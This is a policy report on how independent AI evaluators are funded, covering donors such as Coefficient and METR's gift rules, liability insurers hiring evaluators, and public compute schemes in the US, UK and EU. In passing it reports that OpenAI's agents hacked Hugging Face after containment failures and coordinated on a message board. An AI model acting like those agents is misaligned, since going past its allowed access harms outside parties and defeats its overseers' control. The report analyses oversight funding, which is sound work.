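Foundations and wealthy individuals can pay evaluators without involving a ministry or a developer. An evaluator with enough donations can refuse developers' fees and keep operating after a finding that developers dislike. METR, for example, was receiving no fee from Anthropic when it criticised the company's risk report in May 2026.

Donors can also act before governments do. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. He argues in an interview (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) that government institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that philanthropy can build up expertise for regulators to hire later. For example, Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36,566,000 in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated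 OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in researchers from Redwood and METR to investigate.

Donations did not give the investigators control over the scope of their investigation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that they agreed the scope with OpenAI and that it excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, but they did not examine the training run.

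### METR's donors and its rule on gifts

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR now also thanks individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and funds that pool many donors' money. METR says in *Why donate?* that this wide range of donors keeps its evaluations independent.

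Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an automated profile in a database of non-profits, puts METR's 2025 revenue at $13.6 million and its operating budget at $8.2 million. Each source supplied less than half of the revenue. If METR saved the $5.4 million difference, it could operate at that budget for about eight months without donations.

METR has tightened its rule on gifts from AI developers' employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to such gifts if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. At METR's 2025 revenue, that limit would have allowed almost $6.8 million from people with a stake in the companies it evaluates. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that by March 2026 METR refused money from AI companies' executives and from anyone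 it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and said it was usually stricter in practice. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company.

That wording does not mention former employees, who may still own a lot of shares, or outside investors.

### AVERI's donors and its rule on gifts

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes outside audits of frontier AI and develops standards for them, but it does not sell audits. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. At launch, it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, meant to cover 14 staff for two years (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). That budget works out to about $464,000 per person per year, so the $7.5 million would have lasted about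 14 months at full staffing.

Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists donors including Coefficient, Fathom, Halcyon Futures and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer. Several current and former employees of developers also gave money, none of them executives. According to MINT Research, AVERI's policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies and their executives.

| | METR | AVERI |
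|---|---|---|
| Money | $13.6 million revenue in 2025 | $7.5 million raised by January 2026 |
| Donor supplying more than half | None | None |
| Cash from developers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Gifts from developers' executives | Refuses | Refuses |
| Gifts from developers' other staff | Refuses | Accepts |
| Free use of developers' models | Accepts | Accepts |

Brundage told Kahn that the staff who donate "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. That is probably true of some of them, since people who wanted to protect their employer from scrutiny would be unlikely to support audits. But donors who own shares in a developer might stop giving if an audit hurt the company. This risk is smaller for AVERI than for METR because AVERI mostly studies how to audit.

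AVERI does run pilots, though. In the summer of 2026 it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without pay, using a method that hid the test questions from Google. Donors therefore helped to pay for a useful trial of the method, but the public did not learn how the model had done, because AVERI's report to Google was confidential and neither organization published a safety score.

Some of AVERI's donors also have an interest in its policy advice. The AI Underwriting Company writes standards that auditors could check compliance with, and Fathom campaigns for licensed IVOs. Both would benefit if AVERI persuaded lawmakers to require audits. That could make AVERI too enthusiastic about audits, which is a different problem from being lenient with developers.

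### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient supports much of this field. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026, and at least $34 million since March 2025. Coefficient is also a principal supporter of FAR.AI, which secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Two of FAR.AI's other main supporters, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are also on METR's list. The count of funders behind system cards showed the same kind of concentration.

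In a 2025 post, Coefficient acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged other donors to correct its blind spots. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, quotes the post.

A dominant donor can influence evaluators without asking for anything, because evaluators can guess which projects it will like. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety group, who described "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He is not a neutral source, because Coefficient had declined his request for $1 million, but an evaluator planning next year's work could reasonably see its own position the same way.

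This influence may work against developers. People who donate because they fear an AI catastrophe may prefer alarming findings, and an evaluator might hesitate to tell them that a risk looks small. METR did conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, so donor funding doesn't rule out reassuring results.

Large grants also make income uneven. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. The drop may overstate the problem, because American charities often record an entire multi-year grant in its first year. Redwood kept working by drawing on its savings, and received the $36.6 million grant the following year. A new evaluator without savings might have had to close.

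### The collapse of FTX

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX showed how suddenly a big donor can disappear. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the main funder of the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June, it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned that the fund would probably not honour its commitments.

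*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that some organisations that had already received grants feared the bankruptcy court would claw them back. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began as a team, had received $1.25 million. ARC decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and set it aside (*Funding from FTX*, 2022). It returned the grant in 2024, less legal and administrative costs. ARC called the decision straightforward because it had not spent most of the money and other supporters were happy to replace it. It thought the question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants.

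Savings give an evaluator time to replace a lost donor, and they last longer when each donor supplies a smaller share of its income. An evaluator with a year's spending in reserve could keep all its staff for two and a half years after losing a donor that supplied 40% of its income. If the donor had supplied 80%, the reserve would last 15 months.

Having several donors offers less protection if their wealth all comes from the same source. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. TNW argues that if this money funded the checking of AI companies, the budget would shrink when their shares fell, just as the case for checking them grew stronger. The case would grow stronger if the shares fell after an accident, or if developers responded to the fall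 by cutting their safety teams, but a fall caused by disappointing sales would not by itself make models more dangerous. Either way, donors could reduce the problem by selling AI shares early and paying evaluators several years in advance.

### Donors' ties to developers

FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, an AI developer, while also funding work on AI safety. Several current donors have similar ties to AI developers.

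Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient, and now works at Anthropic. He has disclosed that he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. According to Transformer, he led work on the version of Anthropic's safety policy that recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. He has also said that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do these reviews.

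Coefficient's main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* reports that in 2025 they moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle. If so, the couple would not profit personally from a rise in Anthropic's shares, but the rise could still increase their charitable giving.

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. METR lists the fund's recommendations among its sources of support. METR bans gifts from developers' employees, but the ban does not cover investors such as Tallinn.

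These ties show a motive for favouring Anthropic, but not that anyone has acted on it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had directly influenced Coefficient's grants. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away came from the Facebook fortune. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers actual and perceived conflicts in grant decisions, including possible gains for employees' relatives and others close to them. Such a policy can keep a conflicted employee out of a decision, but it is less able to deal with an outlook that Coefficient's staff share with a former colleague at Anthropic.

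Coefficient could soon depend more on wealth from Anthropic. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Transformer estimated those pledges at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. Smith expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for new AI money. The foundation's wealth is tied to OpenAI, so a grant from it would be awkward for any evaluator that refuses OpenAI's own money.

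Pooled funds could also weaken METR's rule. An Anthropic employee may not give to METR or tell a fund to do so. But suppose Anthropic employees supply 60% of a general fund for AI safety, and its managers independently decide to give METR $2 million. In effect, $1.2 million of that came from Anthropic's staff, although none of them directed it. Transformer expects Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving, and both already support METR. The managers' independence makes this safer than a direct gift, but an evaluator could also ask each fund what share of its money comes from developers' staff and decline that share of the grant.

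### Donations and compulsory audits

Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, and donors could offer to pay for them. The cost would depend mostly on staff time. The estimates in the table are for eight developers, use AVERI's planned spending of $464,000 per person per year, and leave out large computing bills.

| Work on each audit | Cost per audit | Cost for eight developers |
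|---|---|---|
| Four people for three months | about $0.46 million | about $3.7 million |
| Ten people for a year | about $4.6 million | about $37 million |

Philanthropic funders could afford either version. The larger total is about the size of Redwood's grant and less than 2% of the $2 billion Coefficient expects to give away in 2026, though about half of the $2 billion is going to global health charities. METR could not take on much of the work, since two of the larger audits would cost more than its 2025 budget. Staff costs may also rise, because evaluators compete with developers for the same people. Barnes wrote that fundraising somewhat limited METR's recruiting.

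The better objection to philanthropic funding is that developers can easily pay. The Illinois law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, so even the larger audit would cost them less than 1% of a year's revenue. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI says that it charges for its services to avoid subsidising private companies. Donors who paid for compulsory audits would be subsidising rich companies, and would have less money for research that no developer wants to buy.

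Grants also end, but a developer's duty to be audited continues, so if a donor withdrew after three years, the developer would probably start paying an auditor itself. Even while the donor paid, the Illinois law would let the developer choose the auditor.

MINT Research reports that Brundage has raised two options for financing auditing at scale: pooled money from the industry, and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". He does not suggest donations for this purpose. Donors could instead pay for work that fees are unlikely to cover, such as inventing new tests and examining public models without an invitation. They could also support a new evaluator until it has enough clients to risk losing one.

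## Insurers as the party that hires and pays

An insurer that covers a developer's accidents loses money if an evaluation misses a danger, so Brundage and colleagues thought insurers deserved attention as a source of payment for evaluations. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which pays for harm they cause to other people. The insurer would either assess the developer itself or hire an independent evaluator that answered to the insurer.

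The developer would still pay for the evaluation through its premium, but it would not choose the evaluator. The insurer could make coverage conditional on safety fixes and, presumably, on access to models. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, so officials would not need to judge which models were safe. Weil offers this as an alternative to licensed IVOs.

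Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned, backed its founding in 1894. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and Weil thinks this works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they want strict tests. But an AI model that attacks a company's network may harm people who have never dealt with the model's developer, and the developer's customers have less reason to demand protection for them.

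### From expected loss to the choice of evaluator

To set a premium, an insurer starts from its expected loss, the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion. If a safer developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss and a riskier one has a 5% chance, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year for the first and $50 million for the second. Adding 20% for expenses and profit makes the annual premiums $12 million and $60 million.

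If half of all applicants are risky and the insurer can't tell which, it has to charge everyone $36 million. A $3 million evaluation that identifies a safer developer cuts that developer's bill to $15 million, including the evaluation. An insurer that skips the evaluation will lose its safer clients to a rival that offers this price, and will be left with riskier clients who each pay $36 million and cost it $50 million.

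The insurer must also decide how good an evaluator to hire. Suppose it charges $12 million to every developer the evaluator clears, and each riskier developer the evaluator wrongly clears adds $40 million to expected claims.

| | Lenient evaluator | Thorough evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $1 million | $3 million |
| Share of riskier developers it wrongly clears | 50% | 10% |
| Average cost of those mistakes, per applicant | $10 million | $2 million |
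| Total cost to the insurer, per applicant | $11 million | $5 million |

The insurer saves $6 million by hiring the thorough evaluator. A riskier developer would choose the lenient evaluator, because that gives the developer a 50% chance of a premium $48 million lower.

Competition also discourages needlessly harsh evaluations, because an insurer that overcharges a safer developer may lose that customer to a rival. If only one insurer sold compulsory cover, it would have a reason to welcome alarming findings that justified a higher premium.

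A developer may take less care when an insurer pays for its accidents, a problem known as moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring and other precautions more than make up for this. Weil would have developers still pay part of each loss.

### Losses above the policy limit

Now suppose the danger is a $100 billion catastrophe, with a yearly chance of 0.1% at the safer developer and 0.5% at the riskier one. The policy still pays at most $1 billion.

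| | Safer developer | Riskier developer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $500 million | $400 million |
| Expected claims on the insurer | $1 million | $5 million | $4 million |

The insurer bears only 1% of the harm, so its mistakes cost it much less. Of the same two evaluators, the thorough one now saves the insurer $0.8 million in expected claims but still costs $2 million more, so the insurer would hire the lenient one. Yet if every riskier developer that an evaluator caught became as safe as the safer developers, the thorough evaluator would prevent $80 million more in expected harm per applicant than the lenient one.

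A $10 billion limit would make the thorough evaluator worthwhile again, but only if the insurer could pay that much. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. The developer's incentive has a similar gap. An essay in Noema points out that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to limit further damage, and suggests punitive damages as a remedy. Weil would have courts award them after near misses, while the developer can still pay.

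Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses reduce catastrophic risk. For example, the containment failures that let OpenAI's models hack Hugging Face could also contribute to a much worse accident. This argument is convincing for security and monitoring, but less so for biological weapons, where a model could be dangerous without ever having caused a small claim. An insurer worried mainly about copyright suits would pay someone to check a developer's training data before it paid SecureBio to test whether a model helps users work with pathogens.

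### Insurers' appetite for AI risk

Compulsory insurance requires insurers willing to sell it, and many are moving away from covering AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 news story that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were still spreading through general and professional liability policies.

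These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, and some insurers may never apply them. AIG secured the option but said it had no current plans to use it. The evidence about developers is more direct. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company warns in its stock market filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

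The policy limit affects which evaluator an insurer would hire. In the first example, where the loss is $1 billion, a $300 million limit would reduce the thorough evaluator's advantage to $0.4 million per applicant. Specialist AI policies have limits of $25 million to $50 million, and even at $50 million the lenient evaluator would be cheaper overall.

Insurers are wary partly because one fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. They normally rely on most clients having no accident in a given year, but they can't rely on that if all the clients use the same model. CSIS therefore compares AI with terrorism and nuclear power, for which governments have had to support the insurance market. CSIS also recommends licensing IVOs, a policy promoted by Fathom, which sponsored the research.

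Legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they predict that worries about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies cover some AI liability without mentioning it, and that cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of cover before growing into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. But a large market of many small policies would not necessarily include a policy worth several billion dollars for one developer.

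The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), the specialist insurer that donated to AVERI, led a July 2026 report on how to build such a market. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer billions in cover for AI agents by 2030 if the industry coordinates on areas such as incident data, standards and monitoring. It treats catastrophes from frontier AI as a separate problem. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, notes criticism that AIUC has a commercial interest in the growth of specialist cover. Even on this optimistic timetable, if a law required billions in cover next year, probably no insurer would sell it.

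### Pricing catastrophes without a record

Insurers have little past data on AI accidents, and the losses so far vary widely. CSIS lists both a loss of 812 Canadian dollars, after Air Canada's chatbot misled a passenger, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to sell coverage, and that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses.

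The nuclear record is the best evidence for insurers in this role. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, compared with once in 20,000 years in the latest government report at the time. With a hundred reactors running, that means one incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and one every 200 years by the government's. The insurers' estimate proved to be within the right order of magnitude. Trout now works for AIUC, but he completed the research before joining and AIUC did not fund it.

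One good forecast about reactors doesn't show that insurers could forecast as well for AI models, which change every few months. Trout agrees that this speed is a problem, but notes that insurers can stress-test an AI system cheaply, unlike a nuclear plant. These tests show what a model can do under attack, but insurers would still have to guess about criminals, safeguards and luck to estimate how often someone will use it to cause a disaster.

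Cyber insurance is a more recent and less encouraging comparison. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, then doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. Past claims were a poor guide to future ones because attackers kept changing their methods.

Uncertainty could still increase demand for evaluators. Weil expects insurers to charge more when a developer's risks are hard to assess, which would work as a tax on secrecy. In the first example, a safer developer would save $21 million by giving the thorough evaluator access.

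### Competition for lighter checks

Under Weil's plan, developers would no longer choose their evaluators, but they would still choose their insurers. A developer that wanted an easy evaluation could look for an insurer that hired lenient evaluators. Weil answers that the insurer's mistakes would eventually cost it money.

An insurer that checks developers carelessly may not lose money for years. A riskier developer with a 5% yearly chance of a claim has about a 60% chance of going ten years without one. During that time, an insurer that did almost no checking would look more profitable than a careful one, and its managers might collect their bonuses and leave before the first claim arrived.

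Schwarcz and Wolff report a similar problem in cyber insurance, where many insurers still relied on questionnaires instead of more accurate checks because they did not want to upset clients. Insurers set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a client that improved its security often paid no less. Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and clients to press for light checks in AI too.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have begun to scan clients' systems continuously and now agree on requiring certain protections. He adds that even crude pricing can slow reckless growth, because premiums rise with a company's size and activity. That may be right, but an insurer that sets premiums by size doesn't need an evaluator. Trout also suggests that insurers sell policies only to clients that meet a strong safety standard, which would help more. A regulator could require all insurers to do this,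 so that none could win clients by dropping the standard.

AIUC already makes testing a condition of insurance on a small scale. It insures companies' AI agents only if they hold a certificate under its own standard, AIUC-1, which involves third-party evaluations every quarter. But its policies are limited to $50 million, and its best-known client, the voice AI company ElevenLabs, buys cover voluntarily.

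Insurers can have conflicts of interest too. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani used to be METR's chief operating officer, according to Fortune (2025). *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion piece he wrote with his colleagues Trout and Kvist, discloses that he sat on METR's board. If AIUC insured a frontier developer and hired METR to evaluate it, rules that covered only ties between evaluators and developers would not cover Dattani's ties to METR.

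### Liability in court

An insurer pays only when the developer is legally liable, so weak liability law weakens every incentive in this arrangement. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI's comments on California's draft AI policy report, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. In the first example, the thorough evaluator saves the insurer $8 million in expected claims. If victims could recover their losses in only one case in five, the saving would fall to $1.6 million, less than the extra $2 million the evaluator charges.

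Software companies generally disclaim liability in their contracts. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that courts still enforce these disclaimers, although they threw out similar ones for physical products. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Such terms should not bind someone who never signed them, but that person would usually still have to prove that the developer was negligent.

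Insurers can also spend money on avoiding blame instead of preventing harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because a written account might help someone sue. An insurer that hired an AI evaluator could have the same reason to keep a damaging report secret, so Weil's disclosure rule matters even for losses the insurer can afford.

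Trout would make developers liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were negligent, as the law does for nuclear power. Insurers would then gain less from arguing about fault and more from preventing accidents. A legislature would have to settle this question of liability before compulsory insurance could work as Weil intends.

### Captives, mutuals and a federal backstop

A developer that can't buy enough insurance might set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored doing so. If the law accepted captives, the developer could regain control over the choice of evaluator through its subsidiary. Trout proposes barring pure captives, which insure only their owners, and focusing compulsory insurance on catastrophes.

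Trout would prefer a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its clients own together. In a mutual of five equal developers, a $1 billion claim against one would cost the other four $800 million in total. They would therefore want an accurate evaluation of that developer, whereas contributors to a pooled evaluation fund have no such stake in one another's accidents. But because they compete with the developer, they might also want its evaluation to be unfairly harsh. Having independent directors choose the evaluator could reduce this risk. He suggests that if developers would not form a mutual, the government could require insurers to offer cover through a joint company.

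Neither arrangement could pay for the largest disasters. For those, CSIS favours layers of cover modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents. It cites a sketch in AIUC's report in which private cover pays roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool pays up to the low tens of billions, and the federal government backs both. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the scheme now but wait for better data on losses before setting it up.

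If the industry pool were $20 billion, a $100 billion catastrophe would cost the private insurer $0.5 billion, the pool $20 billion and the government $79.5 billion. The government would have the largest financial stake in an accurate evaluation, and could insist on choosing the evaluator for risks such as biological weapons in return for its support. Investors could take on part of the loss through catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes. They would put up money in advance, receive regular payments from the developer, and lose some or all of the money they put up if a defined disaster occurred. They would want to know how likely the disaster was, but someone would still have to hire an evaluator for them.

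## Public research compute for evaluators

Computing power, or compute, is part of the cost of an evaluation, whoever hires the evaluator. An evaluator that gets its compute from a developer still needs that developer's goodwill, even if an insurer or a fund pays its staff. Governments already give researchers free time on supercomputers and could do the same for evaluators. But a supercomputer is little use if the model being tested runs only on the developer's machines.

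### Why evaluations use so much compute

A model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so evaluators repeat their tests. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when success had to be consistent across eight runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs of each task, or about 1,000 runs per model. These should take about a day, but broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and checks for cheating stretch the work to at least a week or two.

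Tasks have also become longer. In MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR, models rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a single run of one of the largest tasks cost $2,600, and the model worked for 19 days without human help.

Evaluators also use compute to draw out abilities that a model doesn't show at first. On an earlier cyber range, AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that performance was still improving at that limit. An evaluator limited to a tenth as many tokens would probably have judged the models less dangerous.

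An evaluator with a poor setup can spend more and still underestimate a model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of running the model on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, both at the "high" reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% for $40,705 with ARC Prize's standard software, and 99.9% for $18,817 with software that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between steps.

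Some research requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. With the weights and enough chips, an evaluator can look for signs of deception inside the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards. Ordinary paid queries return only the model's answers.

### A budget for one evaluation

Published evaluation costs vary by model and benchmark. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks, or about $4,400 per model. The most capable models can cost more to evaluate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, a full run of Artificial Analysis's index, a widely used set of benchmarks, cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, twice as much as for Opus 4.8. Hugging Face puts the cost of PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, at about $9,500.

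The budget below uses some of these prices for a thorough evaluation of one closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private). The cyber line uses the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nine general benchmarks, eight times each | 8 × $4,444 | $35,600 |
| Reproducing research papers, three times | 3 × $9,500 | $28,500 |
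| Long coding projects, ten runs | 10 × $2,600 | $26,000 |
| Cyber range, 12 runs | 12 × $168 | $2,000 |
| Trial runs and restarts | half of the above | $46,000 |
| Total | | about $138,000 |

The total is a rough estimate because the prices come from different models and the allowance for trial runs is a guess. It also excludes staff costs. Twelve such evaluations a year would cost about $1.7 million, or a fifth of METR's operating budget.

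Nearly all of the $138,000 pays for queries to models. Only PaperBench needs a large processor, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that it uses for 12 hours per paper. At Hugging Face's price of $1.50 an hour, the three passes would cost $1,080, or about $1,600 with the allowance for trial runs. Free access to a supercomputer would therefore save this evaluator about 1% of its budget.

Designing new tests can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a harder version of one cyber benchmark would require his team to buy information about unpublished software vulnerabilities. Information about a single vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

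### Dependence on free credits

Compute credits spare evaluators much of this expense, and they can be large. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free, equal to about 7% of METR's annual operating budget. METR (2026), which disclosed the theft in August, didn't notice it sooner partly because it was used to running very large tests. There was also no natural limit on spending, since METR wasn't paying for the credits.

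METR's founder, Barnes, has listed free model access among the organisation's conflicting incentives. A developer annoyed by a critical report could let an evaluator's free credits run out or lower its usage limit, without breaking a contract or asking for money back. The evaluator would then have to pay for access, run fewer tests or study another company's models.

Evaluators with funding can pay to use public models instead of relying on credits, but they can't buy early access to unreleased ones. According to Axios, testers often share a single, rate-limited connection to an unreleased model, and some get days instead of weeks. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because this access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side".

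### Three kinds of compute

Evaluators need compute for three different purposes:

- To query a closed model, they need money or credits. The model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls.
- To run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, they need GPUs of their own or someone else's.
- To study a closed model's internals outside the developer's premises, they need hardware secure enough for the developer to place its weights there, and the developer's agreement or a legal right to insist on it.

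Evaluators can use open-weight models without permission, and no developer can take the weights back, but these models don't fully replace the newest closed ones. On AISI's earlier cyber range, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older, and AISI found a larger gap on the range than on narrower cyber tasks. Evaluators can develop a method on an open model, but they may miss dangers that appear only in stronger models.

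### The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. It connects American researchers and educators with computers, data and models owned by government, universities and companies. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). By then the pilot had served about 900 teams and educators.

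The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for a similar scheme in California, estimates NAIRR's capacity at roughly 5,000 H100s (Nvidia chips common in AI research) and considers this too small for the country's needs. GovCIO's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* lists universities, non-profits and smaller institutions among those the pilot was meant to help, so METR might be eligible.

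Unlike most public schemes, NAIRR also helps researchers query models. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* lists credits for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI is one of NAIRR's private partners, along with Microsoft and Nvidia (GovExec, 2026), so it presumably supplies some of these credits. As with a pooled fund, distributing credits through a public body makes it harder for a developer to punish one critic, but the developer could still reduce its donation.

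Not every donor has this conflict of interest. Voltage Park, a cloud company, promised one million hours on H100s, according to NSF. At Hugging Face's price of $2.50 an hour, those hours are worth $2.5 million.

### The UK and EU schemes

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia superchips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Recent calls also offer time on a third machine, Zenith. Projects must take place in the UK.

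The largest call, which closed in July 2026, offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, according to *AI open access call*. That is about a sixth of what the machine could provide in a year if every GPU ran constantly. The call favoured scientific priorities such as nuclear fusion and medical research, and UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* does not list model evaluation among them.

In the European Union, a joint body called EuroHPC oversees 19 "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers and technical help. By April 2026 it had bought 12 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). The scheme offers up to 339,000 GPU hours a month on one of them, MareNostrum 5 in Spain, according to Granted AI.

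The table compares the main ways to apply. The US waiting times come from Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, the UK times from Ben-Joseph's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR Supercomputers*, and the EU times from LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*. The UK limits come from Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

| Route | GPU hours per project | Main applicants | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
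| US: NAIRR | Varies | US researchers and educators | Monthly allocation cycle |
| UK: Gateway | Up to 10,000 | UK researchers in universities, industry and other organisations | – |
| UK: Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | Small and medium-sized UK businesses developing AI products | At most two weeks |
| EU: Playground | Small amounts | Small companies, startups and new users | 2 working days |
| EU: Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 | Small companies and startups | 4 working days |
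| EU: Large Scale | More than 50,000 | Users with large AI models and applications | Several cut-off dates |

Even the Gateway route could support useful work. Its 10,000 GPU hours would keep eight GPUs running for 52 days, enough for a small team to study an open-weight model's internals. It could also supply the hardware for tests in which a model trains other models, such as those in METR's RE-Bench. Hugging Face calculates that one pass through RE-Bench takes between 56 and 336 H100 hours. If Isambard-AI's chips performed similarly, the award would cover about 30 passes at the higher figure. The evaluator would still have to pay for queries to a closed model.

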